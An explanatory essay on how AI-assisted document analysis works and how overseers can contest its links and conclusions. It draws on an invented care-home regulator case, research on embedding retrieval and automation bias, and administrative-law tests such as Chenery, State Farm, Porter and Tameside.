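# Designing AI-assisted analysis so that human overseers can dispute its links and conclusions

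## How AI-assisted analysis works and where it can be disputed

AI-assisted analysis uses software to sort documents, find evidence in them and write up the results. Public bodies apply it to complaints, consultation responses and case files, and companies that build AI apply it to records of how people use their systems. The product is usually a short text containing a finding that somebody then has to act on. An *overseer* is a person or body entitled to check such an analysis and reject it, such as the official who signs the decision, an inspector, a court, a parliamentary committee or a safety reviewer at an AI company.

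An overseer may dispute a link or a conclusion. A *link* is a connection the system asserts, for example that two reports concern the same event or that a passage supports a claim. A *conclusion* is the finding or recommendation that the links should support. When a summary shows only the conclusion, a reader can disagree with it but lacks *grounds for challenge*, meaning specific information that lets an overseer say what is wrong with a link or conclusion and test it.

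Health and social care already has analysis of this kind. *Give feedback on care*, a public page from England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), describes a search for trends and themes in what people report, sometimes across all the care homes one company owns. The CQC's *Relativity Active Learning* describes a document-review tool that learns from reviewers' earlier decisions and ranks unread documents by likely relevance. The UK government has announced a system that, once complete, could search hospital databases for patterns of abuse, serious injury and death. Inspectors would follow up where concerns arise.

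In a similar invented case, a regulator holds 1,000 complaints about care homes and 220 other documents (inspection reports, letters, pharmacy audits) about one company that runs several of them. Software puts 14 of the complaints in a group labelled "medication errors at one provider". It then fetches six of the 220 documents and writes a note for an inspector, with the conclusion that the company's handling of medicines shows systemic failure. The inspector has to decide whether to start enforcement.

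### Clustering, retrieval and synthesis

Clustering automatically groups items that score as similar. An embedding model, a kind of neural network, first turns each complaint into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. To compare two complaints, the software multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If every list, treated as a vector, has length one, the total lies between −1 and 1, and a higher total means a closer match.

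Real embeddings often have a thousand entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "Mum got her evening tablets twice" becomes (0.8, 0.6), "nobody reordered Dad's pills" becomes (0.6, 0.8), and "the dining room was freezing" becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The two complaints about medicines score (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96. The complaints about the tablets and the dining room score (0.8 × −0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0. The software then groups complaints whose scores with each other are above a threshold that somebody chose.

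This sum doesn't refer to errors or to who runs the home. A person or a language model looks at the group afterwards and gives it a label, which the inspector reads. The label creates 14 links, one for each complaint, and each link goes further than the measurement, which showed only that certain texts resemble each other.

Retrieval, the automatic selection of documents or passages in answer to a query, can use the same arithmetic. The software turns a query such as "medicines management at this company" into an embedding, scores all 220 documents against it and keeps the top six. The cutoff of six is again a setting. The seventh document is excluded even if it scored 0.61 and the sixth scored 0.62.

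*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical limit on what such a ranking can return. It applies when a search returns *k* of *n* documents, each embedding has *d* numbers, and the worst-scoring document in the selection must beat the best one outside it by at least 2γ. If every possible selection is to have a query that returns it, the number of possible selections, C(*n*, *k*), can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d*. This is because each selection needs its own query, those queries must lie some distance apart, and a space of *d* dimensions has room for only so many. For six documents out of 220, there are about 147 billion selections, and with γ at 0.1 each embedding needs at least 11 numbers. Real models use far more, so the inspector's search is well within this particular bound.

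Measured performance is more worrying. Weller's team wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and posed 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right answers in their first hundred results. With only 46 descriptions to search, they still could not place all the right answers in the first twenty. The team designed the test to be hard for embeddings, so the scores are weak evidence about ordinary searches, but they show that even a simple question can return incomplete results. Keyword search scored almost perfectly, but its score on the small collection fell by about 89% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly when given all 46 descriptions at once. A regulator with 220 documents could probably have a model read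 them all, but one with millions will need to rank them first and give the model only the highest-ranked.

Ranking by resemblance also takes little account of time. In *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), six embedding models ranked a current fact above an outdated one that contradicted it in only 45.7 to 55.7% of pairs, which is close to chance. If an old inspection report criticised the company's medicine rounds and a later one cleared them, the inspector has no reason to expect the later report to rank higher.

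Synthesis means writing new text that condenses or combines several sources. A language model receives the 14 complaints, the six documents and an instruction, and writes the note. It may merge two incidents, drop a "nearly", or fill a gap with something that appears in none of the sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research, warns of subtle errors in generated content, including hallucinations (statements without any basis). The model also writes any reason the note gives for its conclusion. Such a *generated rationale* can sound plausible whether or not it reflects what actually produced the conclusion, so checking it requires experiments.

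### Four questions for the inspector

Each operation can go wrong in its own way, so an overseer can ask whether each source is real and correctly reported, whether each link is valid, what the system left out, and whether the conclusion follows.

Suppose the note reports that a nurse gave a resident a double dose in March, but in the complaint it is based on, the resident's daughter stopped the nurse just before she gave it. A near miss is still serious, but the note is wrong. The inspector can check this in a minute if the sentence cites the complaint's number and the relevant passage. This is *provenance*, the record of where each statement came from and what was done to it along the way. Without it, the inspector must read all 14 complaints to check one sentence.

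The links between sources can be wrong even when the sources are genuine and the note quotes them correctly. Two of the 14 complaints come from a brother and sister writing about the same missed dose, and another concerns a home that the company had sold before the incident. The complaints therefore cover 12 separate incidents at the provider, not 14. The label doesn't show these errors, so the inspector needs the list of grouped complaints, with dates and addresses, to find them.

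Rerunning the analysis with a different embedding model of equal quality would be a further check. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that a decision is open to reversal when equally well-supported models disagree about the person concerned. They were writing about predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, but the reasoning also applies to groups. If three complaints drop out of a group whenever another good model sorts them, their membership depends more on the choice of software than on what the relatives wrote.

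Omissions are harder to dispute, because the inspector cannot find them by reading the note. If the document in seventh place was a pharmacy audit that traced several of the errors to packs mislabelled by an outside supplier, every sentence in the note could be true and the overall picture still wrong. The inspector needs *negative provenance*, a record of what the system found but left out, ranked too low or cut off. This may help either side. For example, a complaint about "the wrong blister pack" could have been grouped with deliveries, in which case the company's record is worse than the note suggests.

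The inspector can also dispute the step from the evidence to "systemic failure". Suppose that 140 of the 1,000 complaints concern medicines, and that the company looks after one in ten of the residents in the homes concerned. If those complaints fell evenly across residents, the company would receive 14, which is the number it has. The complaints would then give no sign that this company does worse than others, even if all the sources were real, all the links were sound and nothing was missing. If the company looks after one resident in fifty, its even share is 2.8 complaints, and 14 is five times that. To tell which case applies, the inspector needs the number of residents, which the complaints don't include.

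The same calculation helps assess *materiality*, which is whether correcting an error could have changed the outcome. Removing the two bad links leaves 12 complaints. This barely changes the finding if an even share is 2.8 complaints. If an even share is 14, there was little evidence of a disparity even before the correction.

People catch some of these errors more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as the work of an AI but had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category of the right table. They caught 31% of the errors that could only be recognised by someone who understood the reporting rules. These were crowdworkers looking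 at ten tables, and an inspector knows the rules far better. Even so, the pattern suggests that people checking without help are more likely to miss a bad inference than a misquotation.

### Explanation and contestability

*Contestability* lets someone object to a decision and have the objection change something, whereas an explanation only tells them why the decision was made. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count a review, a correction or a rerun as revocation. They distinguish information that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review, from information that is enough to overturn the decision outright. Their definition requires only the lower standard, which the pharmacy audit easily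 meets. To overturn the finding, the audit would have to account for enough of the errors to leave the rest unremarkable.

Many explanations fall short even of the lower standard. A common type, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have produced a different result, for example "with eleven complaints instead of fourteen, the software would not have flagged this company." The company learns something about the software from this, but not whether any of the 14 complaints was wrongly counted. Freiesleben and colleagues argue formally that such explanations, combined with common sense, can show that a model errs in some case similar to the one in question, but not that it erred in that case. Wrong facts about the person, or neglected evidence that would have reversed the result, do bear on the case itself. An overseer can find these by asking about sources and omissions, but few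 of the usual explanations include this information.

People who are given information about a decision also need a way to challenge it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework. The submissions disagreed about what contestability is, but they generally treated it as a protection for individuals and expected it to work much as it does for human decisions. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out the six elements of the procedure that Lyons's group proposed: a decision, notice of the decision, notice that it can be contested, an explanation, a way to lodge the challenge, and a review. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) focuses on whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and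 receive an explanation and remedy that make sense.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) examines how explaining and contesting AI decisions fit together. It reports interviews of about 90 minutes each with 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions, some of whom had worked on the EU's AI Act. The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision, into groups they chose themselves. They then advised both sides in a dispute, modelled on a French system that predicts welfare fraud, between a claimant the system had flagged and the agency that ran it. Finally, they commented on a map of 648 academic articles.

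The experts often treated explanation as a precondition for contesting a decision. One said that "contesting presupposes understanding". But they meant two different things by explanation, which the researchers call descriptive and normative. For the care company, a descriptive explanation would be that 14 complaints scored above the similarity setting. A normative one would include the rule on medicines that the company broke, why the evidence amounts to a breach, and who is responsible for the decision. Several experts thought that even an accurate description of how the system works could not show that a decision was justified. When the experts sorted the cards, they readily made a group for transparency but split contestation among appeals, audits, rectification and court remedies. Some had never heard the term "contestability".

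They also acknowledged limits. One thought the flagged claimant "doesn't stand a chance" because the choice of indicators had biased the system against people like her. Another feared that an agency that properly opened itself to challenges would be overwhelmed by them. The views of these fourteen people, all speaking about Europe, are good evidence of how specialists think about the issue, but they provide no evidence of whether explanations help anyone win. The earlier experiments that Schmude's team review give mixed evidence on that question. In one, explanations alone did not lead participants to question the decision process, while in another, counterfactual explanations did.

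### The affected person and the overseer

One expert in the study by Schmude and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to "push back" against the information they receive, and wanted affected people to be able to understand their situation and file complaints. These aims differ more than they sound, because regulators and affected people start with different knowledge.

The affected party in the invented case is the company (in a welfare case it would be the claimant). It knows that it had sold one of the homes, that the nurse never gave the second dose, and that a pharmacy audit exists, none of which is in any database. It probably sees only the decision and the reasons. The regulator has good cause to withhold the complainants' names, but without them the company loses the chance to notice that two were siblings. It can still object to the case against it if it gets a list of the sources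 behind the finding, in ordinary language and early enough to answer. If it were shown the six documents, it could immediately point out that the audit was missing.

Huang and Grote stress that a decision-maker may have reasons to hide mistakes and can choose, from several true explanations, the one that suits it. On their account, the affected person has to detect the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* would instead place the burden of proof on whoever operates the system. The second position seems more workable for links and omissions. Although a company can prove that it sold a home, it cannot prove that a group of complaints contains duplicates if it is not allowed to read them.

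The overseer is in nearly the opposite position. An inspector or a court can, in principle, open the whole file, see what ranked seventh and order the analysis run again. Overseers know the rules and see many cases, so they can notice that the tool makes the same mistake about every company with several homes. They can refuse to sign or stop the use of the tool, and they can object to a setting such as a cut-off of six before any finding exists. But they lack first-hand knowledge of the facts. An inspector may see the audit in the ranked list and not understand why it matters until the company explains what it found. Giving the company and the overseer the same page of explanation would therefore not serve either very well.

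Overseers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount what contradicts it. It causes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the general public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a sample from the US military academy at West Point. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies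 that found the bias and four that did not, with weaker effects among experts doing realistic tasks. An inspector is probably less prone to the bias than a crowdworker, but still susceptible.

The design of the checking task also affects how often people object. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the right number whenever they marked one as wrong. Those participants marked fewer numbers as wrong and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%) because they also marked fewer correct numbers as wrong, so the extra work made them more reluctant to object, not simply careless. A regulator can expect the same of its inspectors if its form requires a written justification for rejecting a link but only a single click for accepting it.

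## What the law requires of reasons and of inquiry

A form that requires inspectors to justify a rejection but not an acceptance puts the burden on whoever objects. Administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers, more often puts the burden on the authority that acts. Courts have developed tests for what an authority must explain and what it must find out before it acts. These tests are the closest thing to an existing standard for what an overseer could demand of an AI-assisted analysis.

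Reasons help the person affected decide whether to challenge the decision. If the regulator tells the care company that it relied on 14 complaints about medicines, the company can compare them with its own records and judge whether a challenge is worth the cost. If the regulator cites only "systemic failure", the company's lawyers have to guess at the grounds. A reviewing court needs to know the grounds too, because judges mostly examine how an authority reached its decision. Writing reasons can also improve the decision. An inspector who has to explain in writing why 14 complaints amount to systemic failure may notice that she doesn't know how many residents the company has.

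Countries differ in how widely they impose the duty to give reasons. German law generally requires written administrative decisions to include a statement of grounds. England has no such general duty, as Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explained in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers. Statutes impose one in particular fields, and courts usually imply one where a decision resembles a judge's or where fairness calls for it. For example, when a Home Secretary set a prisoner's tariff, or minimum term, the House of Lords required him to show "how his mind is working".

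### Grounds given at the time

The American rule on reasons comes from a dispute over shares, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company wanted to reorganise it and needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. While the SEC was considering their plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares. Under the final plan, their holdings would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock.

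The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had bought their shares openly and at a fair price. But it ruled that people in their position must not trade in the company's shares while a reorganisation is pending. It approved the plan only on the condition that they gave up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, while the other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company.

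In its decision, the SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already established. The Supreme Court reviewed the cases and found no such principle. By then the SEC had a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule for managers who control the timing of a plan. The Court agreed that the SEC had wide powers to set such standards, but found that the SEC had not used them here. The Court sent the case back because it could uphold an agency's order only on the reasons the agency relied on when it acted.

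The rule follows from who has the power to decide. Congress had given the SEC the power to judge whether reorganisations were fair, so a court that supplied the SEC's missing reason would have been making the SEC's decision for it. By contrast, a higher court will uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because the higher court could have supplied the right reason itself.

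Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the exercise pointless. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under their own plan. He thought the SEC's objection was obvious and that the ruling would only make the agency "use more words". He was partly right. The SEC reconsidered and refused the managers again, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court let that refusal stand. A party who wins on *Chenery* therefore gets a new decision, which may be the same as the old one, but the authority has to commit itself to a ground that its opponents can attack.

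*Chenery* is the classic American case rejecting *after-the-fact justification*, in which an authority composes its reasons after deciding. English courts resist it too, but less strictly. According to Sales, an authority that had to give reasons at the time can't ordinarily expand or change them later, particularly if no record from the time supports the change. Judges worry that even an official acting in good faith will reshape the reasoning to meet the challenge. But when an authority gave no reasons at first, courts have sometimes considered its later letters, and they have sometimes refused a remedy because adequate reasons arrived before the hearing.

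Sales thinks courts should in principle be more willing to accept reasons given after an automated decision, because it may be difficult for a system to produce them at the time without losing the speed that made it attractive. He still thinks courts should examine such reasons closely, especially when the responsible official cannot explain why the system produced its result.

That concession looks too generous for analysis written by a language model. A model can write a fluent reason in seconds, on the day of the decision or a year later, so time pressure is no longer much of an excuse. (Whether machine-written text can count as an authority's reasons is a separate question.) But nobody can reliably reconstruct the ranked list of documents and the settings behind it a year later unless somebody saved them. If the regulator defends its enforcement notice by rerunning the search with an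 updated model, it will be defending a different analysis from the one the inspector read.

### Evidence and its connection to the choice

A reason can be honest and prompt but still bad. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs U.S. federal agencies, requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), a case about seat belts, is the leading decision on what those words mean.

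A federal safety rule required new cars to have passive restraints, meaning airbags or belts that fasten by themselves. In 1981 the Department of Transportation withdrew the rule because, according to LSU Law's summary, the car companies were going to fit automatic belts that people could disconnect. The department's safety agency doubted that such belts would protect many more people than ordinary ones. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had overlooked a critical difference, which is that an ordinary belt does nothing until somebody buckles it, whereas a detachable automatic belt works until somebody disconnects it. The agency had also not explained why it did not simply require belts that couldn't be detached.

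Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Its decision fails if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to pass for expert disagreement. In that case, the second decision differed from the first. The U.S. Department of Justice later told the Court that the Department of Transportation had adopted a new standard that phased passive restraints into all new cars over four years from September 1986.

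Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, match these failures to known weaknesses of language models. A model that handles long documents badly may disregard part of the record, a badly framed prompt may steer it away from an important consideration, and an invented fact contradicts the evidence by definition. The care-home note contains two examples. It leaves out the pharmacy audit, an important aspect of the problem that nobody considered, and without the number of residents it shows no rational connection between 14 complaints and "systemic failure". The audit was in the regulator's own files, but it was ranked seventh and the software stopped at six. The regulator would find it hard to argue on that basis that the document was not before it.

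Ascher and Lewis also think an agency has to justify the model itself. Courts already expect agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods and to defend whatever a challenger disputes. An agency using a language model would likewise have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs and why it trusts them. They also cite a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider public comments. This suggests that a court can overturn a decision because of a distorted summary, even when an official wrote the final text.

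Their argument covers the extreme case in which officials rubber-stamp model-written regulations, and they leave open how much of it applies to lighter uses. Fetching six documents for an inspector is a lighter use. The duty to defend the method probably weakens as the official does more of the reading herself, but the duty to consider important evidence doesn't depend on how modest the tool was.

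### Reasons that a reader can use

English courts demand less of the reasoning than *State Farm* does and focus on whether the reader can follow it. The standard comes from *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), a decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on her own land in the Green Belt, where planning policy allows such development only in "very special circumstances". She had no planning permission and had lost appeals in 1994 and 1998. In 2002 a planning inspector granted permission for her alone.

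His short letter relied on her status as a Gypsy, the lack of any other site for her, and her serious ill health, which a move would probably have made worse. It also explained that he differed from the inspector in 1998 because the council's sites had since filled up and her health had declined considerably. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission and called for "a much fuller analysis", but the Lords restored the permission. Lord Brown accepted that others might have decided differently, but found "no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

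Lord Brown summarised the test in a paragraph that English lawyers still use. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", including how it resolved any dispute of law or fact. They can be brief, and they need not mention every relevant consideration. A challenger must also show that the defect caused substantial prejudice, for instance by leaving real doubt about whether the decision was lawful, or by leaving a disappointed developer unable to judge the chances of a different application. Lord Brown said he hoped his summary would discourage challenges.

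The test helps the care company on any point it has disputed. If the company tells the regulator that two of the 14 complaints describe the same missed dose, and the number of incidents matters to the finding, the decision letter has to show how the inspector resolved the point, not just repeat the group's label.

*Porter* is much less helpful on omissions. The Court of Appeal had also objected that the inspector never considered that Mrs Porter had been living on the site unlawfully. Lord Brown refused to infer that the inspector had forgotten this. The inspector's letter recorded the planning history, and the inspector did not need to discuss the unlawfulness because it was not a main issue. On the authorities Lord Brown cited, a court will not infer from silence that an official misunderstood a main issue unless the other known facts point overwhelmingly to a different decision.

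This generosity makes sense for an experienced inspector who has sat through a public inquiry and read the file, but less sense when software has chosen what she reads. Nobody can presume that she had the seventh document in mind if the system never showed it to her. Lord Brown's tolerance of short reasons also assumed readers who already knew the issues and arguments, as the parties to a planning inquiry do. A company that has seen neither the complaints nor the six documents lacks that knowledge, so brief reasons will leave more of its questions unanswered.

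In EU law, Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to good administration by the EU's own institutions and agencies, which includes the duty to give reasons. The EU's courts expect an institution to disclose its reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the people concerned can defend their rights and the court can review the decision. They require less explanation when a decision follows settled practice.

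In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice applied the duty to a decision based on outside advice. A German university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The European Commission refused because an expert group thought a European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Court found that the Commission always followed the group's opinions, that the group lacked the necessary knowledge of chemistry, biology and geographical sciences, and that the university had never been able to put its case to the group. It held the decision invalid, partly because the Commission had given inadequate reasons. An authority that always follows a search tool is in much the same position as the Commission.

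How far the treaty duty applies to such a tool is less certain. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article about EU bodies that use AI to inform their decisions, calls the duty a useful starting point that leaves several aspects unclear. The article also finds that neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act, which was still a draft when it was written, filled the gaps.

### The duty to make inquiries

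English law also requires an authority to inform itself before it decides, a duty that *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies to AI. The duty is named after a House of Lords case, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The minister thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

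The Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go on, not whether its selection procedure was good. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

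Later courts have kept the duty narrow. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), people who claimed a family connection to Richard III argued that the justice minister should have consulted more widely about where to rebury him. The High Court rejected the claim. As Huq describes the ruling, it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A court won't intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable, but only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. This is known as the *Wednesbury* standard, after a 1948 case. The missing information has to be so central that deciding without it was irrational. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

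Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How much an authority must find out would depend on the statute it is acting under and how heavily it relies on the system. Huq contrasts this with the view of the administrative lawyer Paul Craig, who thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that *Wednesbury* is strict enough and suggests, alternatively, that courts review more searchingly when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate because what counts as central information depends on the circumstances. For an authority that relies heavily on a recommendation, information about whether the system works may be central.

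How much the two approaches differ depends on what the official does with the output. Suppose the regulator knows only its supplier's claim that the search finds 90% of relevant documents in a test on American court records. If the inspector reads all 220 documents anyway, the weakness of that evidence hardly matters, and she would have no difficulty under either approach. If she reads only the six, the regulator does not know how much its search misses in care records. A court could well call that irrational under the ordinary standard, as Huq proposes.

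An inspector who reads the six documents and spot-checks ten more falls between those cases. Under the *Plantagenet* approach the regulator would probably win, since testing the tool on care records would have been sensible but failing to do so isn't obviously irrational. Under a stricter standard it might lose. Most real uses probably fall in this middle range, where Craig has the stronger argument on principle. Courts give officials latitude over which facts to pursue because those choices are specific to a case and take time. But the regulator needs to test a search tool only once, and an undetected fault affects every company it inspects.

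The practical objection to Craig is that English judicial review is poorly equipped to assess software. Courts ordinarily hear no oral evidence and little expert evidence, and disclosure of documents is not automatic. They rely instead on a duty of candour, which requires the authority to explain the relevant facts fully. Sales expects challenges to automated decisions to require more experts, possibly with cross-examination, and special arrangements to protect commercially sensitive code. He acknowledges that all of this will be slow and expensive.

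He also says courts should check that a human decision-maker considered certain matters, including whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurately the system performs in live use, how much weight to give factors outside the algorithm, and how uncertain the causal relationships are between its inputs and its predictions. A court that did this would come close to Huq's result on different grounds, since an official who never asked about live performance would have ignored a relevant consideration. But a lecture, a blog post and a textbook don't bind any court, so the *Plantagenet* minimum is the only requirement an authority can be sure of when deciding what to test today.

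### Statutory rights and the gap they leave

Legislation gives people more specific rights, but mostly for decisions that a machine makes on its own. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has required safeguards for significant decisions that use personal data and are based solely on automated processing. The safeguards must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As Huq points out, these safeguards do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

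The EU's Court of Justice explained what information such a right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer asked the credit agency how it had reached its assessment. The Court held that the GDPR entitles a person in this position to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the interests involved.

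The Court thought it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation has the weakness Freiesleben and colleagues identified, since the customer could not learn from it whether the agency had the right income on file. The actual inputs are more useful to someone who wants to dispute the assessment, so the ruling helps most where the explanation includes them.

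Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies more readily to AI-assisted analysis, because it doesn't require the decision to be wholly automated. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's eligibility for public benefits. However, a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome, and a supplier could easily describe a search or grouping tool that way.

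Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act, and Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, expected the proposal to simplify some of its provisions. The proposal would also postpone the rules on high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends, in some cases until December 2027. Anyone who wants to use the article needs to check first which timetable is in force.

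None of these rights would do much for the care company. It has no data protection rights because it is not an individual, and the Act's list does not obviously cover a tool that searches complaints about businesses. An individual would often fare little better. Suppose a benefits officer reads an AI summary of a claimant's medical file, thinks about it properly and refuses the claim. Her involvement is meaningful by any ordinary standard, so Article 22C gives the claimant nothing. But if the summary left out a consultant's letter, she judged the claim using only the part of the file that the software had selected.

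EU data protection law can sometimes apply to the analysis that precedes a decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. But a score is a single number that largely determines the outcome, and a court probably would not treat a summary or a reading list the same way.

A stricter idea of human oversight would narrow the gap in England. Sales suggests that an authority could lawfully use an automated system if the official can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the power and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. The benefits officer unknowingly fails only the last condition. In some countries, duties arise when software is involved in a decision, even if a human is involved too. Ferrari Zumbini reports that French authorities must tell people when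 an individual decision rests on automated processing and, on request, explain the system's rules. She also reports that Dutch courts require authorities to disclose the relevant data and assumptions, including the inputs about the person. She proposes treating hybrid decisions as a separate class from human and automated ones.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in a way that affects them, and called the law "patchy and confused". People in Britain who don't know that AI was used may never ask about it. For decisions that a human formally makes, the main legal protections are the older duties to give reasons and to inquire, which apply whether or not anyone knows that software was involved.

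### From legal tests to requirements on a system

Designers can also draw ideas from administrative law. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) turns each feature of Australian administrative law that helps people contest government decisions into a question for designers. The paper begins with a case from Houston, where a school district had used a private company's statistical scores to dismiss teachers. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued that this violated their right to due process, because they couldn't meaningfully challenge the scores without the source code and methods, which the company would not release.

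In Australia, a person with a right to appeal can ask for a *statement of reasons*, which should contain the findings on material questions of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. This format suits AI-assisted analysis well because it separates these three parts, which a generated summary tends to mix. For the care company, the findings would be the incidents, the evidence would be the numbered complaints and documents, and the reasons would include the comparison with the number of residents.

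Lyons and colleagues mostly ask questions and leave the answers to designers. The tests in this section suggest some of those answers:

| Legal test | What an analysis system would need to provide |
|---|---|
| *Chenery* | A saved copy of the sources, links, settings and rationale as the official saw them, with anything added later marked as such |
| *State Farm* | The evidence for and against each conclusion, and the step that connects it to the conclusion |
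| *Porter* | A way to trace each disputed point to the passages that bear on it, so that the official can answer it in plain words |
| EU duty to state reasons | An account of the reasoning clear enough for the affected person to respond and a court to check |
| *Tameside*, as Huq reads it | Test results on the kind of documents in question, available before anyone relies on the tool |
| Article 22C, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and Article 86 | Notice of what the software did, the data it used about the person, and a route to somebody who can change the result |

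Good practice in the Australian system is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let them respond first, so the care company could raise the audit before the inspector signs. Lyons and colleagues also ask whether an algorithm that reviews its own decision would just repeat it. Running the analysis again with a different model would help with this. They ask, too, whether an authority can decide again after a successful challenge without the input that turned out to be wrong. An analysis system could support this by letting an overseer remove a document or split a duplicated pair and then recalculate.

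Lyons's team compiled the framework informally, drawing on the lead author's legal training and government experience and then brainstorming. It is therefore better evidence of what designers should consider than of what works. The team acknowledges that some features designed for human officials may not fit algorithms, and that a statement of reasons will be difficult to produce from an opaque system.

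The larger problem is that these duties bind the authority and usually don't extend to the tools it uses internally. A court applying *Porter* reads the decision letter. If the inspector checks the complaints herself and writes a clear letter, the regulator can satisfy the test even with software that records nothing. Nor will a perfect log make up for a letter that ignores the main dispute. The table's requirements therefore bind a supplier only indirectly, through what the authority must be able to show later. An authority that wants to rely on a tool has to write those requirements into the contract, or it may end up, like Houston, defending a result it can't explain.

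The argument for leaving the tool out of the stated reasons is persuasive for a model's internal calculations, but much less so for the cutoff of six. Courts have never asked for an account of what went on in an official's brain. They ask for a legal reason, a normative explanation that a list of similarity scores can't supply. But the cutoff resembles a clerk removing papers from the file before the official opens it, and a court that learned of this would want to know which papers were removed.

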